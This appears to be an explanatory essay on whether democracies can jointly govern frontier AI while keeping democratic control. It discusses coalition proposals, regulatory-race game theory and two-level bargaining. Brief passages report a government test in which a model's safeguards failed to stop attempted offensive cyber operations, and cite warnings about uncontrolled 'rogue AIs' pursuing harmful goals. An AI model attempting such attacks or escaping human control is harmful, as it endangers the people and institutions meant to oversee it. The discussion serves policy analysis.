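# Whether democracies can coordinate on governing advanced AI without losing democratic control

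## What would count as coordination, and what as democratic control?

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable current general AI systems and their expected successors. A handful of companies build these systems, people in most countries can use them, and since about 2023 governments have been trying to agree on how to govern them. Many politicians, researchers and AI executives think democracies should govern them together, because the technology crosses borders too easily for any one parliament to control. Critics worry that joint action moves decisions to ministers, agencies and firms that voters cannot easily check. Whether democracies can coordinate and still keep control depends a good deal on what "coordination" and "democratic control" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

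### What advanced AI is and who has it

These systems have a wider range of uses than earlier software. The same model can write a program, summarise a contract and suggest an experiment, and its makers find out what it can do largely by trying it. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that language models' skill at programming surprised their developers. They also compare AI with electricity, which was general-purpose, and nuclear energy, which posed an immediate threat to national security. Advanced AI has both properties, while the older technologies each had only one. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold can speed up drug discovery but also help someone develop a biological weapon.

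A cyberattack exercise gives some sense of what current AI models can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, use a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports that the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average. Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target.

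Few organisations can afford to be frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three main contenders at the very front: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI computing power that the research group Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the capacity they use from cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

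Governments have spent little on AI compared with private investors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for 2013–2024, while private investors invested $285.9 billion in American AI in 2025 alone. European public contracts came to about $3.7 billion over the same period as the US figure. So companies own the machines and know most about the models, and they have been disclosing less. Lynch's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the average score on an index of developers' openness fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that the most capable models are often the least transparent.

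Chinese developers are the closest rivals to American ones, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's capability index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Lynch puts the American lead at only 2.7% in March 2026 on a different performance ranking. The two figures may be consistent, since a few percent on a ranking can equal several months of progress.

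The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that the Chinese company DeepSeek chose for its model V4 Pro, the model looked about two months behind its American rivals. It was eight months behind on the tests that CAISI (2026) ran, some of which were unpublished. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it fixed its list of tests in advance, and its figure is close to Epoch AI's average.

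AI capability is also spread across more firms in China than in the United States. Gul describes dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models, including a food-delivery company. The US government could bring most American frontier developers together in one small meeting, which the Chinese government probably could not do with its own.

### A ladder of coordination

Coordination is any arrangement by which states align their AI policies. Arrangements differ mainly in how much freedom to act alone a state gives up, and they form a rough ladder:

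1. Exchanging information. Governments tell one another what they have learned about models and risks. The network of national AI safety institutes that grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park is an example.
2. Common testing methods. Governments agree on how to measure a model, as the British and American institutes did when they put Kimi K3 through the same exercises and published one report.
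3. Mutual recognition of tests. Each state accepts the other's results and does not repeat the work. Medicines offer a working case: the European Union and the United States rely on each other's inspections of drug factories.
4. Shared access and export rules. States agree on who may obtain chips or models. An export control is a government rule that forbids or licenses the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners, and the American curbs on high-end chips that DW, the German broadcaster, describes are one. The "trusted partners" scheme that leaders discussed at the June 2026 G7 summit would work from the other side, by giving chosen allies access to restricted American models.
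5. A binding treaty. States take on legal duties towards one another. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024.
6. A joint laboratory. States pay for and run a research centre together, as European governments have done in particle physics since the 1950s at CERN, near Geneva.

Kerry and colleagues consider a single world authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency premature for a technology that changes this fast, and they prefer many overlapping arrangements. Their argument is about effectiveness, which is a separate question from democratic control. More formal coordination does not necessarily weaken democratic control, since a treaty usually has to get through parliaments, while two agencies can settle a testing method by email without any legislator hearing of it.

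### Four tests of democratic control

The American political scientist Robert Dahl offered what is still a handy starting point. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, imagines a few hundred people drawing up a constitution for an association and works out what they need if they are to count as political equals. He arrives at five criteria:

- effective participation: everyone can make their views known before a decision
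- voting equality: every vote counts the same
- enlightened understanding: everyone has a fair chance to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences
- control of the agenda: the members decide what comes up for decision, and can reopen anything
- inclusion: practically all adults have these rights

Dahl's criteria describe how a group should make decisions, but they are less useful for assessing how somebody else carries those decisions out. Grant and Keohane (2005) cover that stage in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, where they define accountability as the right of some people to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not.

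Together, these ideas give a working definition of democratic control as the public's ability to authorise, contest, oversee and reverse decisions through elected bodies, courts and open debate. Four tests follow from this definition.

The first test is authorisation by elected bodies. A legislature, or a government that answers to one, must have granted the power before anyone uses it, because delegation, as Grant and Keohane argue, separates authority from raw power. Voters have to delegate because they cannot decide everything themselves. Dahl calculated that a member of the US House of Representatives who gave ten minutes to each adult in the district, eight hours a day, would need more than twenty years.

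The second test is informed public debate, which combines Dahl's criteria of participation and understanding. If a parliament votes for a power that neither its members nor their voters understand, the vote is a formality. Advanced AI makes this test harder than usual to pass because companies hold so much of the relevant knowledge and publish less each year.

The third test is oversight with the power to sanction. A committee needs information to judge when sanctions are warranted, and it needs sanctions to act on what it learns. Grant and Keohane add that people must also agree on the standards and on who is entitled to apply them. In their example, senior World Bank officials who severely antagonise the US government have had to resign, so the bank is accountable to that government, but the poor people affected by its loans have no comparable power over it. For oversight to count as democratic,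 the power to punish has to trace back to voters through a parliament or a court.

The last condition for democratic control is the ability to amend an agreement or withdraw from it. Dahl shows why with a story about property owners who dislike equality. They propose a constitution with free discussion and equal votes, but only an executive committee of the largest owners may put items on the agenda, so nothing the owners dislike ever comes to a vote. An international agreement that no later parliament can reopen has much the same effect. A right to withdraw also has to be usable, and it may not be if a country's hospitals and ministries all run on a partner's models.

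Dahl's fifth criterion, inclusion, is hard to apply internationally because it is unclear who should be included. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough to earn a say, anyone who buys petrol could demand a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They find no global public that could fill the role that a national public fills within a country. It is therefore sensible to apply the four tests to each participating state and its own voters. This leaves out people in countries outside an arrangement, who may be affected by it without having any say. Good democratic control inside the member states may even make things worse for them.

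None of the tests measures whether a policy is popular or whether it works. A president who banned a dangerous model by a decree with no basis in law would fail on authorisation even if 80% of the public supported her. A secretive agency would fail on debate and oversight even if it made excellent decisions for years, and nobody outside it could tell if those decisions got worse. A foolish law can also pass the tests if a parliament debates it openly, enacts it, supervises it and keeps the right to repeal it.

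Dahl thought some tension between control and effectiveness was inescapable, because a larger political unit can deal better with big problems but its citizens have to hand more decisions to others. He also insisted that no real democracy fully meets his criteria. The four tests are likewise best treated as matters of degree, and a proposed arrangement is best compared with what would happen without it.

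### A problem with two halves

Without coordination, the outcome may not be very democratic. Grant and Keohane note that multinational firms, unlike international organisations, hold power that nobody delegated to them. A voter in Lyon or Osaka has no say in when a Californian company releases a model, and a national parliament that wants a say has little time to get one. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes parliaments and regulators as struggling to keep pace with technologies that advance faster than the law.

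The release of Kimi K3 shows how little time governments can have to respond to a new model. Moonshot AI released it on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by July 27. Anybody with suitable hardware could then download and run it. The British and American institutes published their assessment on July 23, finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. One week was fast for two governments, but it left only four days before the weights were due, too little time for a legislature to pass a considered law.

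Borders make the problem worse because a country can restrain its own companies but not those abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. If that lag holds, a country that restrains its own companies may gain only a few months before something similar is available from abroad. This is the main argument for a coalition of democracies, a proposed group that would align its AI rules and share chips and benefits.

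The other half of the problem is that the remedies may take decisions away from voters. Dahl wrote that citizens find it extremely difficult to control foreign policy even in old democracies, and far more difficult to control international organisations. His evidence was the European Union of the 1990s, which had elections and a parliament but settled its crucial decisions by bargaining among political and bureaucratic elites. Grant and Keohane think pessimists of this kind pose too stark a choice. International organisations depend on member states for their powers and budgets, and are in many respects more accountable than powerful states are. That seems right, but they are accountable to governments, and Grant and Keohane acknowledge that such supervision is only as democratic as the states that carry it out. Much then depends on whether voters can follow what their own ministers agree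 to abroad, a question addressed by theories of international bargaining.

The same measure can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose three democracies pass laws that let their testing institutes jointly block any model that fails a shared test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. The institutes keep the questions secret, with good reason, because published questions could instruct attackers and would let developers train their models to pass. A model fails, and nobody in the three countries can buy it.

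The measure passes on authorisation, because three parliaments voted for the power. It passes on withdrawal if each country can leave at, say, six months' notice. It does badly on public debate, because citizens can argue about whether to have a test but cannot judge whether this one measures anything useful or how many harmless models it would stop. It passes on oversight if a court or a committee of legislators with security clearance can examine the questions, overturn a result and remove the people responsible for a bad one. It fails if only the institutes and their ministers see the questions, because the developer then has no one to appeal to and voters cannot tell whom to blame. The institutes could fix some of these problems by publishing retired questions and error rates after a year or two, though by then the blocked model would be long out of date.

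## Why do some argue that democracies must act together on advanced AI?

People who want democracies to govern advanced AI together usually combine five claims. They argue that the dangers cross borders, that a state that regulates alone loses business to laxer states, and that democracies together control the supply chain for AI chips. They also argue that an authoritarian lead in AI would endanger free countries, and that governments can test models better and more cheaply as a group. Each claim rests on its own premises, and several of them support cooperation with China about as well as they support a coalition against it.

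### Three proposals

In *Agile Alliances* (2020), CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, advised the United States to develop "a democratic way of AI" with its allies. CSET worried mainly about what authoritarian governments would do with the technology, and cited an estimate that more than 100 countries buy surveillance and censorship equipment from China and Russia, receive training in it or imitate their methods. It recommended that the allies defend against these practices, pool data and research, and project influence through common standards. Under these headings it listed ten initiatives and the best partners for each. Britain, Germany and Japan are on most of the lists, while Taiwan is only on the one for chips.

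In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, warned about "rogue AIs", powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not any human intended it. He expected regulation to reduce this danger but not remove it, because some countries would have weak rules and some people would ignore them. As a backup, he proposed a network of laboratories in several democracies that would build AI to defend against rogue AI.

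Bengio's laboratories would be nonprofit and independent of governments, though mostly publicly funded. They would keep much of their research confidential so that attackers could not study it, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power. It would also work with a global body that includes nondemocratic countries. Bengio wants several laboratories so that if one democracy collapsed, or one laboratory produced a rogue system, the others would have AI of similar strength to counter it. The secrecy would make informed public debate difficult, and Bengio asks for "multilateral checks and balances" without designing them.

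Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the broadest of the three plans in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for a global coalition of democracies with six operating goals:

- Members share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries.
- They coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and their police and intelligence agencies track misuse together.
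- They use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's benefits faster, for example by harmonising how they approve medicines.
- They defend one another with AI and against adversaries' AI, and make sure that they produce enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power.
- They reject AI-powered repression and keep legal safeguards against it at home.
- They coordinate economic support, since a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others.

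The coalition would start with ideologically aligned democracies. It would then admit less naturally aligned countries that are willing to meet its standards in return for the benefits, and ideally it would eventually include the whole world. Amodei wants to make membership attractive and the disadvantages of staying outside clear. He also writes that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

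That promise is hard to reconcile with the goals. A member would have to match the others' export controls and maintain particular safeguards at home, so its full authority seems to amount to a right to join and a right to leave. This arrangement formally passes the test of withdrawal, but less convincingly the more a country relies on the coalition for chips and defence. Amodei does not say who would judge whether a country meets the standards, or whether members' parliaments would vote on them.

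Amodei also has a stake in the outcome. Anthropic sells frontier models, chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and the coalition's likely members are among its customers. The Decoder, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, reports that the company filed a draft for a stock-market listing the same month. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The domestic half of the plan only partly fits that accusation, because its testing rules would apply to Anthropic but not to start-ups. They would cover developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

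*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged an American-led coalition at a closed-door lunch during the June G7 summit. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international testing forum instead. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

### Dangers that cross borders

A dangerous virus designed with an AI model would not stay in the country that licensed the model's developer. The argument for joint action depends on two premises: that such harm spreads across borders, and that no state can keep it out alone. Few people dispute either. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published, nine governments and nine companies agreed that the risks of frontier models are "inherently global" and that no single state, company or international organisation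 can manage them all.

But this argument also applies to countries outside a democratic coalition. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) points out that a biological weapon or an AI system out of control could harm members and non-members alike. He thinks any serious system for managing such risks needs verification and legitimacy, both of which a closed group will struggle to achieve. Verification requires inspectors to have access wherever the risks are, including in countries that the members distrust. Legitimacy, in his view, requires that those who have to follow the rules had some part in writing them. Developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyberdefences leave many of them badly exposed.

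Ryan cites nuclear agreements as a precedent, because states designed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections for rivals as well as friends. But he acknowledges that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of negotiation, and the talks collapsed. He takes this as a reason to start designing verification early.

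His proposal has four steps: a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI, a central role for the most exposed countries in setting testing standards, inspection methods that can work between rivals, and a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

Ryan is right about where the risks are, but his precedents are less encouraging than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty won broad membership but let five states keep their nuclear weapons, so its members were not bound by the same rules. The failure of 2001 also suggests that including everyone can make it harder to agree on inspection. A world body with power to restrict models might have more legitimacy abroad than a coalition, but it would be further from any country's voters and so harder for them to oversee.

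### The fear of regulating alone

A country may want strict rules but hesitate to adopt them because it fears that developers and investment will go elsewhere. A simple game shows how this could happen. Two states, A and B, each choose strict or lax rules for AI developers. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B strict | B lax |
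|---|---|---|
| A strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 from strict rules and 4 from lax ones, because lax rules attract B's business. If B is lax, A gets 0 from strict rules and 1 from lax ones. So A does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose lax rules and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

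States can solve this problem by agreeing to a penalty for breaking their promise to be strict. If the penalty is more than 1 point, strict rules become the better choice in every case. Without a penalty, each state still gains a point by breaking the promise.

Repetition can also keep states strict, without a court. Suppose the states choose every year, each values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and each will go lax for good if the other cheats. Staying strict brings 3 a year, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while cheating brings 4 once and 1 a year after that, worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Staying strict is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more, which is not a demanding condition. But each state must be able to see what the other is doing, so Ryan's point about verification applies here too.

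Now suppose that one state hosts nearly all the developers. The host gets 3 from strict rules and 4 from lax ones whatever the other state does, because the other has hardly any AI industry to attract or protect. The other state gets 3 if the host is strict and 1 if the host is lax, but it can't sway the host by promising to be strict or threatening to be lax. A treaty of mutual strictness would lower the host's payoff from 4 to 3, so the host would refuse.

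The two states could still strike a bargain. The other state would gain 2 points from a strict host, so it could offer the host something worth between 1 and 2 points in return, such as access to its market or to chip-making machines. Without a bargain, the host would regulate only if its domestic politics changed, with voters becoming alarmed enough to make strict rules worth more to it than lax ones.

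Relations between the United States and its allies look more like this second game. Although France and Canada have their own developers, few in Washington fear losing the industry to them. American opponents of regulation name China as the competitor. So if the race argument supports any agreement, it supports one between Washington and Beijing more than one among democracies.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, studied how financial rules were made in the 1980s and 1990s, when the United States and Britain dominated world markets. American and British regulators agreed on how much capital a bank must hold against losses, although the theory of a race to the bottom predicted ever looser rules. Japan, Germany and France accepted the scheme with minor changes, by some accounts because they feared that their banks would otherwise not meet the standard in the two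 main financial centres. Many developing countries later adopted it voluntarily, because good regulation made their banks look less risky.

Simmons also describes the reverse case, in which a rule raises the profits of anyone who ignores it. Economic sanctions have this effect, and so would a ban on an AI capability that customers badly want. Smaller states then have a reason to resist, and the dominant state has to press them, often through an international institution. Required safety tests may work more like bank capital rules, if hospitals and ministries prefer to buy models that have passed. Neither route is especially democratic for the states that follow. Simmons concludes that the dominant centres imposed most of this harmonisation, sometimes without consulting the regulators who had to adapt.

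*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, gives some evidence of how large the penalty for regulating alone is. GovAI examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in Britain. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model arrived late in either market.

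These figures suggest a modest disadvantage that has been shrinking. But they cover only product launches, not where companies build data centres or hire researchers. The data also end before August 2026, when the AI Act's rules for the most general models became enforceable. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theoretic study, notes that companies may relocate to escape burdensome rules, but leaves competition between regulatory blocs to future work.

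Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes these payoffs in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that governments drop safeguards because of three false assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation much, and that speed makes a country safer. His evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental rules, which may not carry over to AI. But if he is right, a state gains less from having lax rules while its neighbour is strict. Suppose its payoff is 2 instead of 4. Both states will then stay strict as long as each expects the other to, so an agreement only has to reassure them and needs no penalties.

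Governments act on the fear of falling behind, whether or not it is justified. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* traces the EU's push to simplify its digital rules to Mario Draghi's 2024 report, which warned that Europe was losing the innovation race to America and China. The European Commission later proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, after what AIhub describes as intense pressure from tech companies and the Trump administration.

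### Control of the chip supply chain

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Supporters of a coalition infer that friendly states, by acting together, can decide who gets to train frontier models. In 2020, CSET recommended that the United States and its partners "exploit hardware chokepoints", and named Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands as the key partners. Its stated aim was to keep China dependent on imported chips. Amodei goes further and wants to deny China frontier chips altogether. He credits American export controls with much of America's lead.

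Joint action matters because breaking ranks is profitable. Simmons' example of sanctions implies that each supplier that stops selling raises the price the remaining ones can charge, so a single defector can undo much of the effort. The United States has been gathering partners. The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and economic security, had 24 member countries in June. In November, nine governments agreed to identify and protect AI technology and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

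The United States may itself undermine the chip export controls it leads. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that it has repeatedly loosened them, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also expect better algorithms to let developers do more with ordinary hardware in the long run. If so, chip controls can delay China but cannot prevent it from building advanced AI.

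The chokepoint argument does not depend on democracy, because a chokepoint works if the states that control it cooperate. CSET's list includes Singapore, where one party has governed since before independence, and leaves out many democracies that do not make anything chip factories need.

### The danger of an authoritarian lead

Amodei expects powerful AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He says a country facing a rival whose AI is three years ahead would be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also fears that AI could make dictatorship permanent, since machines that watch everyone and drones that obey any order would replace people who might refuse. Bengio thinks authoritarian governments are more likely than democracies to make reckless decisions about dangerous systems, because they lack checks and balances and care most about keeping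 power.

The case for democracies securing a lead depends on whether they can get far enough ahead and whether trying would bring about something worse. The average American lead is seven months, about a fifth of the three years in Amodei's comparison. A short lead could matter more if AI systems begin to improve their successors very quickly, but nobody knows how much more.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, concentrates on what the attempt might bring about. In *The Hopium Wars* he answers an earlier version of Amodei's plan, which supporters called the "entente" and which included "scaling quickly" to gain an advantage. Tegmark reasons in steps:

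1. If the West races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental work at human level, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
4. So whoever gets there first will probably build something that nobody controls, and both sides lose.

Tegmark calls this a suicide race because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would end up no better off than the loser. In the game above, that would mean no country could get the payoff of 4 for getting ahead. He wants each country to adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any AI tool that met the standards, but AGI would have to wait until someone could show that it was controllable. Once the United States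 and China had such standards, they could harmonise them and jointly press the rest of the world to follow. This joint pressure would give voters in smaller democracies no more say than an American-led coalition would, and probably less.

Tegmark's whole argument depends on his third step. If a lead gives developers time to make their systems safe, the race looks less suicidal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a government willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and they see little sign of one in Washington. Amodei's 2026 version partly addresses Tegmark's concern, since it would let governments block models that fail safety tests. But it still aims to outcompete the regimes outside, and a government that believes it is in a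 race will find it hard to block its own best model.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they trace much of the race story to American companies and commentators with an interest in telling it. China might start racing if it came to believe the story. They warn that a race could also weaken democratic control, because it encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and because an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

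Bengio's network of laboratories would guard against that last danger. A coalition in which one member hosts nearly all the developers would not.

### Shared testing

Testing frontier models takes scarce experts, secret test questions and a lot of computing power, and countries that work together can avoid duplicating much of that effort. Amodei argues that common rules would protect the public better and burden companies less, because developers could meet one set of compatible standards and regulators could learn from each other. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that two institutes can work together quickly.

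The signatories in Paris committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a standard format for publishing non-sensitive findings, and a shared public repository. If they follow through, citizens and legislators will be able to compare results across countries, which they mostly cannot do now.

Countries that pool their testing risk all missing the same dangers. If twelve countries rely on one test for biological danger and the test misses something, all twelve will approve the model. Bengio argues for having several laboratories because research does best when groups pursue different approaches and share what they find. That argument applies just as well to testing. Governments could share results and keep some of their methods separate, though they would save less than if they pooled everything.

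Democracy plays a limited part here as well. The governments listed on Government.nl include Bahrain, a monarchy whose king appoints the government, and Sierra Leone, but not the United States or China. OpenAI and Anthropic signed for themselves, and Google did not. The framework therefore has the cooperation of two of the three leading developers, but not of the United States, the only government that could compel all three.

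### Which arguments call for democracies in particular?

Of the arguments for acting together, only the fear that authoritarian states will lead in AI depends on a claim about democracy. If AI can entrench dictators, it matters who leads and whether courts and elections can restrain them. A coalition that admitted any government willing to buy chips would then defeat its own purpose. Cooperation on defence and the most sensitive research also calls for partners who trust one another, which shared democratic institutions help with but do not guarantee.

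The chip argument supports cooperation among the states that hold the chokepoints. The other three arguments support wider cooperation. Dangers that cross borders concern every state that has a dangerous model or is exposed to one. A regulatory race can end only if the states competing in it agree to stop. Tests are most useful where the riskiest models are, and some of those models are Chinese.

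Amodei proposes admitting rivals later, but critics of blocs want them included from the start. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) argues that bilateral and regional deals have already made international rules less open and less inclusive, and proposes giving a United Nations scientific panel a coordinating role. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) finds a "glaring absence" of leadership from the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America in the main initiatives so far. Countries that did not help write a bloc's standards may see little reason to adopt them.

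Wider membership also has drawbacks. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts clubs whose members share values before they discuss AI, such as the Global Partnership on AI, with the open organisation that China has proposed. An open organisation attracts more members because they have to agree on less. China's principles for AI governance stress sovereignty and development, so an institution built on them would be unlikely to ask whether its members' parliaments or courts can check what their governments do with AI.

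A government could try to keep defence and chips among democracies while working on safety with everyone, but the two efforts interfere with each other. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, which they think might succeed even if other agreements fail. Bengio's plan handles this conflict better than Amodei's. Under it, democracies would keep their defensive research to themselves, share safety methods with all countries through a global body, and give up trying to dominate, the aim most likely to provoke a rival.

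## Can governments cooperate abroad and still answer to voters at home?

A government's ministers and officials negotiate with other countries mostly in private, whether those countries are fellow democracies or rivals. They then bring home a text that other people must approve. Voters' control over the result depends on who those people are and how much of the text they can still change. Political scientists developed a theory of this in the 1980s, with trade deals and economic summits in mind. Most of it applies to AI, though AI also raises some problems of its own.

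### Negotiating at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a national leader as playing at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. He calls the agreements that the domestic side would accept in a yes-or-no vote its "win-set". The vote has to be yes or no because any amendment at home reopens the talks abroad. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

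Suppose countries A and B are negotiating common tests for frontier models, and strictness runs from 0 (no tests) to 100. A hosts several developers, and its legislature would ratify anything from 20 to 50. B hosts none, and its legislature would ratify anything from 40 to 80. The table shows these invented numbers and three variations.

| Who must approve in A | What A would accept | What B would accept | Possible deals |
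|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 20–50 | 40–80 | 40–50 |
| Legislature, after some lobbying | 20–42 | 40–80 | 40–42 |
| Legislature, after heavy lobbying | 20–35 | 40–80 | none |
| President alone | 20–55 | 40–80 | 40–55 |

In the second row, A's negotiators can truthfully tell B that their legislature will reject anything above 42, so they get the lenient tests it prefers. A stubborn legislature helps its negotiators bargain. American negotiators used this advantage in the 1970s when they warned Panama that any canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. But in the third row the legislature is so stubborn that the talks fail.

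A's president can make a deal possible again with an executive agreement, an international commitment that a government makes without asking the legislature to ratify it. If the president would accept tests as strict as 55, the two sides could agree on anything from 40 to 55. Every deal in that range is stricter than the legislature's limit of 35, so the agreement would exist only because the president had bypassed the legislature. A would also bargain from a weaker position, because its president could no longer reject terms on the grounds that the legislature would refuse them.

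Some domestic checks remain even then. Putnam counts any domestic decision that an agreement needs to take effect as ratification, even without a vote. For example, labour unions can defeat a debt deal with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by refusing to cooperate with the spending cuts it requires. Similarly, A's developers could refuse to hand over unreleased models until a law compels them, and the legislature could decline to fund the testing office. A would then break its promise because it could not keep it, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection".

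These informal vetoes are not necessarily democratic. In 1930 the Japanese constitution, as people then read it, gave the armed forces a special say over a naval treaty. A company that holds the only copy of a model has a comparable veto over a testing agreement, even though voters never gave it that power.

### How negotiators gain power at home

Leaders sometimes want the foreign pressure they complain about. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, West Germany promised a stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that in each government a minority already favoured the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it past opponents at home. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public, and only his closest advisers suspected that he "let himself be pushed".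 American officials occasionally invited other governments to press Washington harder on oil imports.

The Bonn promises were public, and the leaders who made them still had to face elections. Even so, a voter who disliked the German stimulus would have had trouble knowing whom to blame. A minister who privately wants looser or tougher AI rules than parliament does could likewise present them as a concession to other governments, and this would be harder to detect if the talks were secret.

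The yes-or-no vote also gives the negotiator control of the agenda. Putnam has an example with three options, which can be adapted to AI. Of 100 legislators, 45 like secret joint tests best, then no deal, then joint tests with published results. Another 45 like published tests best, then no deal, then secret tests. The last 10 prefer published tests to secret ones, and either to no deal. Published tests would beat secret tests by 55 to 45. But secret tests would also beat no deal by 55 to 45, so a minister who prefers secrecy can submit only that version and win. The legislature would then have authorised the agreement, even though a majority of its members preferred published tests and never got to vote on them.

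Professional diplomats value secrecy partly because publicity draws in groups that would lose little if the talks failed, which narrows the range of deals that can pass. Officials whom voters cannot easily reach have the widest range of possible deals. That is why some reformers in the 1980s wanted central bankers to handle more of the coordination between economies. Putnam says in a footnote that whether this is desirable for democracy is "quite another matter".

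Countries also differ in how freely they can reject an agreement. A self-sufficient country loses little if talks collapse, so it makes fewer agreements and bargains harder, while a small, open economy has more reason to accept the terms it can get. In AI, the United States is close to the first case and most of its allies are closer to the second. Legislators in an allied parliament can have the full legal right to reject an American draft and still find that doing so would do their country too much harm.

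The United States has tried a compromise between letting legislators rewrite a deal and leaving them out. In the 1960s Congress refused to scrap a customs rule that American negotiators had promised to drop, and other countries became wary of American promises. A 1974 trade law therefore guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on the finished deal and set up committees through which private-sector groups could advise negotiators during the talks. Congress could still reject a deal, and the people most likely to object heard about problems early. For AI, such committees would need members from outside the industry, or the developers would be advising on their own rules.

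### Dahl's objection and the replies

In *Can international organizations be democratic?*, Robert Dahl (1999) takes his doubts about international organisations further than in his 1998 book, arguing that such an organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He again starts from citizens' weak control over foreign policy even at home, and expects their control over a body shared by many countries to be weaker still.

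Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, objects that critics compare international bodies with an ideal no country meets. Real democracies let experts approve medicines because few people have time to study each drug. In his view, an international body that does about as well as the national institutions it partly replaces deserves the benefit of the doubt.

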